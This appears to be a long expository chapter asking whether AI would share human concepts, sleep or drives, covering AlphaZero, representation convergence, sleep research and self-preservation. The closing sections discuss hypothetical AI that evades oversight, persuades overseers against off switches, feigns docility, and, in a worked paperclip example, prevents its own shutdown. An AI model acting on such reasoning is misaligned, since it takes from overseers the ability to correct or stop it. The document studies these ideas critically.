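Like AlphaZero, a human beginner tends to count pieces before learning to worry about the king. But AlphaZero started with different openings from those of early human chess and tried a greater variety of moves. Its evaluation of threats also grew closer to Stockfish's for a while, then diverged again as it became stronger.

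These results are good evidence that a learner can arrive at human concepts without human examples. They are weaker evidence for Minsky's claim about objects, because AlphaZero's input already had a separate grid for each type of piece, so it never had to discover that there were objects. The rules of chess, which people invented, also define some of the concepts, such as check. King safety is a better example, since no rule mentions it. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge.

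A search for human concepts in an AI cannot find concepts that humans lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts. They searched for patterns of activity in AlphaZero that were consistently stronger for the line of play its search preferred than for worse lines it had considered. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another AI play similar positions better, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from those of grandmasters.

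In one chess position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook and attack Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to prepare, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to put the concepts behind such plans into words without oversimplifying them.

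Schut and colleagues showed four leading grandmasters examples of new concepts from AlphaZero. Afterwards, the grandmasters seemed better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions that used the same concepts, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves. Four players are too few to say how well such teaching works in general, but the result does show that a concept can be new to people and still learnable. The new concepts often combined familiar ones in ways that go against the usual chess advice. They are not a representative sample of AlphaZero's concepts, because the team discarded any that they could not teach to another AI.

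Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess program, which uses the same type of network as language models. The network processes a position in stages called layers. In the early layers, they could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, and they describe the network as drifting towards "alien representations". But accuracy may have fallen because the last layers have to produce a move, which no longer requires a record of who controls the centre.

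### Do all networks end up with the same picture of the world?

Chess is a tiny world with fixed rules, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim. It suggests that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from pictures or from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. Huh and colleagues propose that pictures and sentences are like shadows of one reality, and that networks are recovering that reality from them.

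We can't compare two networks number by number, because each has its own internal code. But we can compare which things each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched:

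score = average of |A ∩ B| / k

A is the set of nearest pictures, B is the set of pictures whose captions are nearest, |A ∩ B| is the number that appear in both, and k is 10. A picture of a lighthouse that shares two neighbours with its caption scores 0.2. Two identical networks would score 1, and two unrelated ones about 0.01.

Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, although the highest agreement score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. Among the 78 vision models they also compared with one another, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

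They suggest several reasons for this. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The last of these is close to Minsky's sparseness principle. They also give a mathematical argument. Some networks learn by judging which things occur together, and the similarity that such a network assigns to two things, a and b, should approach

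log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each occurring at all. If beaches and parasols occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the formula gives log 4. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one description, the probabilities would be the same in both, so a network that learned from pictures and one that learned from text would end up with the same similarities.

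Networks trained only on text arrange the names of colours much as people perceive the colours themselves. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur near one another in photographs. But the photographs are not fully independent of human vision, because cameras record red, green and blue to suit the three types of colour receptor in human eyes.

Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse.

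### How much of the agreement is real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some similarity measures give higher scores by chance when networks use longer lists of numbers to represent each input. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so networks with more layers have more chances of a high score.

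To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and measured the similarity again many times. They then counted only the part of the real score above τ, a level that the shuffled data rarely exceeded:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Here s is the original score, and the corrected score is 0 if s is below τ. If s is 0.55 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.25. For one measure of overall similarity, the correction lowered the correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

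Even that agreement may be rough. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 pictures are too few to test it. If the collection contains only three pictures of cars, any two sensible models will treat them as neighbours. With thousands of cars, a vision model might pick one photographed from the same angle as the nearest neighbour, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million pictures, the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself still worked.

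The score did not fall when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, however large the collection was. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists largely of differences in warmth, and a bat's of echoes.

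Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend levelled off in recent language models, at least when they judged the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues think poor captions may be partly responsible. With careful, human-written descriptions, the correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement.

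This restores support for the trend, but not for the stronger claim that networks are converging on one detailed picture of the world. Herbst and colleagues also used only 1,024 pictures at a time, and agreement between vision and language models remained far below agreement between models of the same kind. A rising score can also be misleading. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that some language models represent different captions of the same scene more consistently than others do, and that the score reflects this consistency as well as any real agreement about the scene.

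Shared human data could explain much of the remaining agreement. People took the photographs, mostly of things that interested them, and wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. A network trained on pictures of dogs and one trained on sentences about dogs may both have the category "dog" because people care about dogs. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to make AI resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A more informative test would compare networks trained on recordings that nobody had selected or described, such as years of vibrations from the sea floor.

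There is also a philosophical difficulty in saying what a network represents. Suppose part of a network becomes active whenever the network is shown a horse, and also when it is shown a cow on a dark night. Does that part represent horses and sometimes activate by mistake, or does it represent "horse or cow in the dark"? Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity can't solve it, because they record only which things vary together. Even if two networks had matching patterns, we would not know that both represented horses.

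### Concepts that people lack

Pierucci and colleagues point out that separately trained models could learn the same distinction even if people had no adequate concept for it. They call the search for such distinctions xeno-interpretability.

Researchers who look inside language models keep finding familiar concepts, such as truth, refusal and emotions. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of why we have seen no aliens in such a large universe. Their explanation is that researchers mostly look for what they can already name. A probe needs examples that a person has labelled, and researchers often judge even methods that start without labels successful only if someone can describe what they found. The familiar results may therefore be due more to how researchers search than to what the models contain.

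Language models may share many of our concepts, since they learn mostly from human writing. Pierucci and colleagues accept that they do, and doubt only that everything useful inside a model has to be a human concept. A familiar concept can also take an unexpected form. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and use the circle to do arithmetic with them. Nobody taught them to do this, but it makes sense to us once we know about it, since the days repeat in a cycle.

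Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to find a distinction that a model makes without first understanding it. Researchers would look for a pattern that appears reliably in certain situations and predictably changes the model's behaviour when they strengthen or remove it. If the pattern stays stable but every attempt to describe it in words fails, it is a candidate for a concept people lack. Good candidates might come from machines with unfamiliar senses. An electronic nose, for example, detects chemicals with a set of gas sensors, and a network that learns from its signals may group substances in useful ways that match no smell we can recognise.

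We might be able to learn an AI's concept even if we failed to describe it. Schut and colleagues struggled to put AlphaZero's plans into words, but the grandmasters in their study seemed to learn them from examples. People learn to recognise a friend's walk in the same way, and few could explain how they do it.

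## Would it need to sleep?

Sleep is a good test of whether a trait that looks universal in animals would also appear in machines. Nearly every animal that biologists have examined closely seems to sleep, even though it can't feed, mate or watch for predators while asleep. If any bodily need comes with having a mind, sleep is a likely one.

### Sleep without a brain

Biologists can't record brain waves from an animal with no brain, so they judge whether it is asleep by its behaviour. Fraigne, Torontali and Pressey (2026), in *Looking back*, give the usual criteria. A sleeping animal keeps still in a posture typical of its species, responds less to its surroundings, and can wake up. It also makes up for lost sleep later, which a merely idle animal would have no reason to do.

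The jellyfish *Cassiopea*, which has neurons but no brain, meets these criteria. It pulses its body to supply its tissues with oxygen and food. In 2017 researchers found that it pulsed more slowly at night and was harder to rouse. When they kept it awake for the last six hours of the night, it made up for the lost sleep the next morning.

Hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has no brain or internal daily clock, but it has a state much like sleep. *Effect of temperature cycles on the sleep-like state in Hydra vulgaris* (Sato, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2025) found that hydras slept more in the dark than in the light, and more at 10 °C than at 20 °C. Cold hydras were also harder to wake with a bright light. When the researchers cut some hydras in two, the top halves still slept more in the dark.

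Jellyfish and hydras probably inherited sleep from an ancestor they share with us. Melatonin, which helps to regulate sleep in people, also makes hydras rest for longer. In *Sleeping upside-down*, Abrams, Ohdera and colleagues (2025) suppressed the gene for a receptor that keeps *Cassiopea* jellyfish awake, and the jellyfish slept during the day. The researchers think that similar receptors have regulated sleep since early in animal evolution. If humans and jellyfish did inherit sleep from the same ancestor, the huge number of sleeping species is much weaker evidence about intelligent machines than it seems. But sleep has survived in both lineages for more than 500 million years despite its dangers, so it presumably does something that animals can't easily do without. Whether a machine would need sleep depends on what sleep does for animals.

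Sleep may have begun as a way for animals to stay inactive during the hours that suit them less. Fraigne and colleagues discuss a 2020 proposal that every animal benefits from doing this because none can be well adapted to both day and night. The jellyfish *Cassiopea* lives with algae that make food from sunlight, so it has less to gain from being active in the dark. A solar-powered robot might shut down at night for a similar reason, but a computer in a data centre can work equally well at any hour.

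### Repairing cells

Neurons seem to accumulate damage while an animal is awake and repair it during sleep. In *Sleep increases chromosome dynamics to enable reduction of accumulating DNA damage*, Zada, Bronshtein and colleagues (2019) watched single neurons in live zebrafish and found that DNA breaks accumulated while the fish were awake. Chromosomes moved more during sleep, and the number of breaks fell only if this movement increased.

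Raphaël Aguillon, Lior Appelbaum and colleagues have since found a similar pattern in jellyfish and sea anemones, which sleep for about a third of the day. According to Nature Asia's *Evolution* (2026), DNA damage in the animals' neurons rose while they were awake and fell while they slept. They also slept more when something other than wakefulness damaged their DNA, which suggests that the damage helps cause sleep.

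Fraigne and colleagues still leave open whether the need for repair drove the evolution of sleep, or whether cells take advantage of a quiet period that exists for some other reason. *Elevated DNA damage without signs of aging in the short-sleeping Mexican cavefish* reports that these fish, which sleep unusually little, have elevated DNA damage but show no signs of aging, so some animals may be able to live with the damage.

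Sleep may also result from the way animals get their energy. Cells pass electrons from food along a chain of proteins to oxygen. When more electrons enter the chain than the cell needs, some leak out and form molecules that damage its membranes. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) found that this surplus builds up during waking in a small group of neurons that put fruit flies to sleep. When the researchers altered these neurons to use up more electrons, the flies slept less. When they powered the neurons partly with light, which left more electrons unused, the flies slept more. The researchers suggest that sleep "may be an inescapable consequence of aerobic metabolism".

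A computer has no DNA and doesn't breathe, so it can't have either problem. Its parts wear out and its memory picks up errors, but many servers correct such errors while they run, and engineers can move a program to another machine before they replace a broken part. So even if animals sleep for repair, the need for repair gives a machine almost no reason to sleep.

### Scaling back connections

Learning might make machines need rest too. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed in 2003 that waking experience strengthens the connections between neurons overall, and that deep sleep weakens them again. Without this weakening, the connections would use more and more energy and eventually have little room left to grow, which would make learning harder.

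A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran into a similar problem by accident. *Using Sinusoidally-Modulated Noise as a Surrogate for Slow-Wave Sleep* (Watkins, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes their simulation of a spiking network, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses as real ones do. The network learned to rebuild small greyscale pictures from a set of visual features. The features were reasonable at first, but the network's connections kept getting stronger until the neurons fired continuously and the features became meaningless.

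The team tried several kinds of noise as a remedy. They had the most success when they interrupted the pictures with random noise that swelled and faded in slow waves, roughly like brain activity in deep sleep. The learning rule stayed the same. Any neuron that responded to the noise became weaker, until it responded to a few real pictures and rarely to noise. The network then remained stable and its reconstructions steadily improved, though the team lacked the computing power to continue until learning was complete.

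Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Artificial brains may need sleep too* (2020) announced that intelligent machines "may need to sleep as much as we do". In the same statement, however, the team member Garrett Kenyon explained that most AI researchers never meet this instability. They can use normalisation, a calculation that keeps the strengths of connections within bounds. One common version divides each of a neuron's connection strengths by their combined length:

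new wᵢ = wᵢ / √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Suppose a neuron has two connections with strengths 3 and 4. Their combined length is 5, so normalisation divides each by 5, giving 0.6 and 0.8. If learning had doubled them to 6 and 8, the result would be the same. An ordinary computer can do this after every step of learning, without taking the pictures away.

The non-spiking version of the Los Alamos network did that. The spiking version was meant for chips that work more like brains, where each connection changes using only the information available there. So the experiment is evidence that machines with that restriction need sleep, but people could choose not to build such machines.

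### Replaying memories

Animals also seem to use sleep to make memories last. The hippocampus, a fast-learning part of the brain, stores the day's experiences and replays them during sleep to the cortex, which learns more slowly. *Phasor Agents* (2026) credits Wilson and McNaughton with the first evidence of this, in 1994, when they found that neurons that fired in sequence as an animal moved through a maze fired in the same sequence when it later slept.

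An artificial network that learns one task and then another often loses the first, because the new training changes the connections that the old task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and replay might solve it. A Spanish speaker who takes up Italian may mix in some Spanish for a while, but does not suddenly lose all their Spanish.

In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) taught a network to recognise the ten handwritten digits, two at a time. By the end it got only about 19% of digits right, roughly what it would score if it knew only the last pair. They then added a sleep phase after each pair. During this phase the network saw no old digits and received no correct answers. Its input was random dots, which lit up more often where the training images had been bright on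 average. A connection became stronger if the two neurons it joined fired one after the other, and weaker if the receiving neuron fired while the sending one was silent.

Tadros and colleagues compared this with several alternatives, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Training method | Digits correct | Photographs correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
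| Two categories at a time | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| The same, with sleep phases | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| The same, mixing in 0.75% of the old examples | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| Old examples and sleep phases together | 86.5% | 58.2% |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 77.0% | 34.2% |
| All ten categories at once | 98.0% | 72.4% |

Sleep recovered much of what the network seemed to have lost, so its connections must still have held some information about the old digits. A simpler test with four patterns of 100 pixels showed how this could happen. When the old and new patterns shared many pixels, the network mistook the old patterns for new ones, because the shared pixels now favoured the new answers. Sleep changed the connections from pixels found only in the old patterns so that those pixels counted against the new answers.

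But the table also shows that a network can remember without sleeping. Orthogonal weight modification restricts each weight change to directions that interfere little with earlier tasks. It beat sleep easily on the digits, though not on the photographs. Mixing in under 1% of the old examples did even better on the digits. DQN, the Atari player, stored past moments from its games and trained on random samples of them as it played. Computers can keep exact copies of what they have seen, but brains can't, which may be why brains need a more roundabout form of replay.

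Later work has mostly combined these methods. *Phasor Agents* describes a 2025 study in which Kubo and colleagues added a small store of old examples to the sleep phase used by Tadros and colleagues, which further improved long-term memory.

### Does it have to stop work?

Gwern Branwen's essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* argues that robots could meet all these needs without having to "shut down for 8 hours per day while twitching occasionally". If dreaming improves an animal's model of the world, a server farm can do the same job while the robot is busy. If dreaming trains movement, engineers can do that in one long training run and copy the result into every robot of that model. If sleep stops connections from growing too strong, normalisation can do that instead. The essay also treats play and curiosity as solutions to problems that many machines won't have.

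This is a strong argument against the claim that every intelligent machine must sleep. The point about copying is especially hard to answer, because one copy can keep working while another sorts through its memories, and the two can then swap. Dolphins do something similar by resting half of the brain at a time. However, the working copy will have learned new things in the meantime, and these have to be combined with the other copy's sorted memories. For a robot exploring alone under the ice of a distant moon, with one small computer and a poor radio link, stopping for a while might be simpler.

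Today's language models do a wide range of intellectual work at any hour, which is good evidence that using intelligence doesn't require sleep. They provide less evidence about whether acquiring it does. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) points out that most models stop changing once developers release them, and compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones. Such a model can use what is in its current conversation, but loses that knowledge afterwards unless something else stores it. Because the model learns nothing permanently while working, it has no new memories to consolidate.

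### Processing memories between tasks

To let models keep learning, Behrouz and colleagues propose a sleep phase with little or no new input. First, the model activates spare parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have recently learned. It then "dreams" by writing practice material for itself and training on it. In one test, the model had to learn facts from passages of text and answer questions about them. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) reports accuracy of 46.2% with the full procedure, 36.2% without dreaming, and 31.9% at baseline. So most of the improvement came from dreaming rather than from storing what the model had recently learned.

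A language model can keep only a limited amount of text in view. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) describe a model that sleeps when that space is full. During sleep it stops taking input, goes over the text several times, stores the result in a compact memory and clears the space. In one task the model read four strings of 24 binary digits, clearing its view after each one. It later had to give the first digit each string would have after a fixed rule had transformed it many times. An ordinary version did much worse as the number of transformations grew, even though it had no more to remember. Going over the text more times during sleep improved results, especially on the problems that needed the most steps.

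Other systems leave the network unchanged. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) has an idle model study a document and work out things that people may ask about. This works best when the document makes the questions predictable.

*SCM* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that stores concepts and the links between them. The system starts a sleep cycle when the memory becomes too disordered or contradictory, when an hour has passed, or when someone tells it to. The cycle replays recent episodes, strengthens links between concepts that occurred together, and then reduces every link by 20%, so a link that isn't reinforced falls to about a third of its strength after five cycles. The system then makes new combinations in a dreaming stage and deletes concepts that score too low for importance and recency. The design borrows from both the replay theory and Tononi and Cirelli's theory.

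These systems only partly meet the criteria biologists use to decide whether jellyfish sleep. The model that Lee and colleagues built comes closest, since it takes no input during the process and begins when its space is full, a little like an animal that grows sleepier the longer it stays awake. But a jellyfish can catch up on lost sleep in the morning, whereas if the model cleared its space without storing the text, a longer sleep later could not bring the text back. The other systems don't need to be unresponsive, because an engineer could let one copy of an agent answer questions while another reorganised its memory. These systems share one of sleep's functions, but calling the whole process sleep overstates the resemblance.

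Designers also added these phases deliberately, and several took the idea from animal research, so the phases are poor evidence that learning machines need to rest.

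## Would it want food, sex or its own survival?

Animals looked for food and mates, and fled from danger, long before any of them had general intelligence. So, as with sleep, we would expect humans to have these drives whether or not general intelligence requires them. To judge whether a machine would have them too, we need to know what produces them in animals.

An intelligent alien would probably share some of our bodily drives, because it would have evolved too. Bostrom adds that an alien from a social species might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind wouldn't necessarily have any of these motives, because natural selection didn't shape what it wants.

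### Where the brain gets its drives

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks it learns from scratch. Its outputs are useless early in life, when they might just make a baby's limbs twitch, but they gradually become useful with experience. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, learns little and mostly follows instructions in the genes. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, describes the same division and compares the cortex to an untrained neural network that could learn to drive a car or produce language.

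In rough outline, hunger on this model begins when the hypothalamus detects that the body is short of energy. When the animal eats, the smaller part sends a reward signal to the larger part, which strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to the food. The baby in Pope and Turner's example learned to find juice in much the same way.

The same kind of learning can produce very different animals if the rewards differ. A squirrel's cortex may learn in much the same way as ours, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts. The brainstem can also act before the cortex has learned anything. A mouse that had to learn from experience to flee birds of prey might be killed first, but mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run when it detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often such a bird.

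If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy the learning part of the brain without copying hunger or lust, because the circuits behind those drives are in other parts of the brain. They would still need something to supply rewards, but they could choose what it rewards. Byrnes expects them to build in the few drives that a general intelligence needs in order to learn, possibly including curiosity, and to invent others. A company might reward its AI for increasing a bank balance, something no animal's brainstem rewards. The AI would lack hunger, pain and fear of spiders unless somebody worked out how they operate and decided to add them.

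Recent surveys of cell types across the whole brain fit this model. They found the greatest variety in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons. We would expect this if the small part consisted of many special-purpose circuits and the large part repeated a few general designs. But the surveys don't show how much of the cortex's work is learned, which is the more disputed half of the model.

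Differences between people are further evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on every bodily drive. Some people feel no sexual attraction to anyone and can do mathematics as well as anybody else. People born with a rare genetic condition can't feel pain. Many of them have ordinary intelligence, but they may bite their tongues badly or walk on a broken ankle without noticing. Pain protects the body more than it helps people think, so a machine with no body to protect would lose little by not having it.

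### Building something like hunger

Engineers can also give a machine something like hunger on purpose. They usually start from homeostasis, the process that keeps internal states such as temperature and blood sugar within the range compatible with life. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) showed how to turn this into a reward for reinforcement learning. Each internal state has an ideal value, called its set point. The drive is the distance between the animal's current state and its set points, and the reward for an action is how much it reduces that distance.

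Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple version that uses ordinary straight-line distance. For an animal that needs only food and water, it is

d = √((f* − f)² + (w* − w)²)

reward = d before − d after

Here f and w are the animal's current levels of food and water, and f* and w* are the set points. Suppose the animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, so d is 5. A meal worth 3 units reduces d to 4, for a reward of 1. If the animal were not thirsty, the same meal would reduce d from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. Real animals also value food less when they badly need something else. If the animal needed neither food nor water, the meal would take it 3 units past its set point for food, for a reward of −3.

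Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which collects as much of this reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its set points, if it gives less weight to later rewards. Without that discount, the total reward would equal the starting distance from the set points minus the final distance, so an animal that nearly starved before its evening meal would score as well as one that ate at noon.

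An agent with this kind of reward can also learn to act before it needs anything. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because it lost reward when its temperature fell.

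A robot could treat its battery level and temperature in this way. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also suggests monitoring motor strain, and weighting such needs so that success at a task could not make up for serious internal damage. The robot would then have a drive, but only because its designers chose the formula. A chess program can play well without set points for food or water.

### Does intelligence need something at stake?

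Some researchers think a machine needs a drive to preserve itself to be properly intelligent. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observe that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals. They argue that an agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of self-preservation, as living things do. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their proposal as building robots that can sense danger to their own existence, and so would have to develop feelings to guide them away from it.

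In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested part of this idea on a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They made digits from 5 to 9 raise the network's learning rate (how much each new example changes the network) and digits from 0 to 4 lower it. Once every 100 digits, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect. The idea was that a network that misread digits would make bad choices and harm its own ability to learn.

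The researchers then kept swapping labels, so that every picture of a 0 might suddenly count as a 9. An ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one when the labels stayed the same. But when the researchers made a swap every 100 digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable network kept improving.

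This doesn't show that the vulnerability itself helped. In Man and colleagues' published algorithm, the network's guess about the digit determines whether it tries a higher or a lower learning rate, and it keeps the new rate only if that improves its accuracy on recent examples. This is close to an ordinary search for a good learning rate, in which the guess only sets the direction. A network could run such a search without being at risk. The researchers compared their design with a fixed rate and with one that drifted randomly, but not with standard methods of adjusting the rate.

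Enactive theories of mind offer a more general reason to think that intelligence needs a body. On these theories, a creature perceives and thinks by engaging with its surroundings, without first building a picture of them in its head. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a living thing constantly has to maintain itself, so its actions can go well or badly for it. This gives it its own standard of success and helps it decide which of the countless things around it are relevant. They argue that language models have no such standard, because the models imitate human text and can't evaluate their own outputs without outside signals.

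Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, similarly argues that things matter to organisms because organisms depend precariously on their environment. Bruiger warns that a machine with the same dependence would have a will of its own, so people who tried to automate everything might lose control.

Jaeger (2023) takes the most extreme position in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that true general intelligence requires real agency, which in turn requires a drive towards self-preservation. In Jaeger's view, even a bacterium pursues its own goals when it swims towards food, because it has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, whereas an algorithm can pursue only goals that came from people. Jaeger predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

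Language models are a serious problem for this view. They have no metabolism, yet they can write programs, explain puns and help with problems that users can barely describe. Jaeger thought that algorithms could not deal with ambiguity or ill-defined problems. If general intelligence is a broad ability to learn and solve problems, a machine can evidently have a great deal of it with nothing at stake. But Jaeger's definition also requires the ability to set one's own goals, so a machine could outdo every mathematician, lawyer and engineer and still not meet it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "general intelligence" means.

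A weaker version of the view could still be true. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, and may have picked up our sense of what is worth noticing from it. A machine trained without human text would need another source for that sense. AlphaZero learned to play without one, but only in games whose rules define success.

### What selection favours

People choose which AI systems to keep, copy and improve, so something like evolution might give machines a survival drive that nobody designed. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, doubts that it does so by default. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, he points out that animals that fail to keep themselves alive leave no descendants. Developers instead select AI for usefulness, and nothing in that process rewards a system for lasting longer. When a network performs badly, they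 adjust it to reduce its errors, and they keep the designs and training methods that produce good results.

Drexler compares AI to domestic animals such as dairy cattle, which produce far more milk than their wild ancestors did but need people to look after them. He also questions whether an AI system has a single self to preserve. One application may use dozens of models for a moment each, and many copies of a system may share what each learns. Drexler worries more about AI that becomes too good at pleasing people, much as social media became too good at holding their attention.

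Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a much more alarming conclusion. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. He imagines companies giving AI agents more and more freedom to keep up with their rivals. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. An agent will also stay in use longer if it persuades its overseers that an off switch makes it less reliable.

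Hendrycks expects such pressures to favour agents that preserve themselves and gain power. He thinks many generations of software could pass in a few minutes. The agents could be selfish without intending to be. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. Genes for this behaviour spread even though no lion is trying to spread them.

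The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders produced meek and obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. To predict which traits will spread, we need to know who controls reproduction, and so far people have controlled it for AI. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making copies of itself and competing with other models. Engineers can also borrow a rival's idea or redesign a system completely, whereas natural selection works mostly through small changes that parents pass to their offspring.

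Boudry and Friederich don't consider domesticated AI safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal machines. They also share Hendrycks's concern about "feral" AI, which copies itself without human supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies varied and had to compete for computing power and money, selection could favour selfishness, as it does in wild animals. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving the outcome to blind competition.

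An AI that already valued its survival, and understood how people were selecting it, could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply counts against the claim that natural selection would create selfish AI, but a system might still acquire some selfishness in another way, such as during training, and then hide it.

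Boudry and Friederich seem right about current conditions, but being useful can also help an AI last longer. Suppose the users of an AI companion grow so fond of it that they protest when its developer tries to retire it. It will stay in service longer than a less lovable one, and other developers may copy the traits that made people fond of it. The companion doesn't have to want to survive for this to happen, just as dogs didn't have to want the traits that people bred into them.

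Even feral AI is unlikely to feel sexual desire. In animals, desire leads to mating, which combines the genes of two parents. A program can copy itself whole or take useful code from another program, and neither requires sexual desire.

### Survival as a means to an end

A machine without a survival drive could still have a reason to survive. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that such aims help with most final goals, whether curing malaria or counting grains of sand.

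Suppose a machine values only paperclips and would make 1,000 a day for the next ten days. There is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off before it starts. If it does nothing, the expected total is 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 paperclips. If it first makes sure that nobody can switch it off, which takes as long as making 100 paperclips, the expected total is 9,900. It will therefore protect itself, although its utility function doesn't include survival.

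Now suppose that its owner wants to replace it with a machine that will certainly make 1,200 paperclips a day. The old machine can expect 12,000 paperclips if it lets this happen, so it should switch itself off. Bostrom similarly thinks that a software agent may care more about preserving its goal than itself, since a copy with the same goal could carry on the work. But people don't usually become less afraid of dying when they learn that an equally good colleague will take over their job.

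The paperclip machine would also want electricity, but only to make paperclips, not the way a hungry animal wants food. It would stop wanting more energy once more was no longer useful, and it would drain its battery if that produced one more paperclip.

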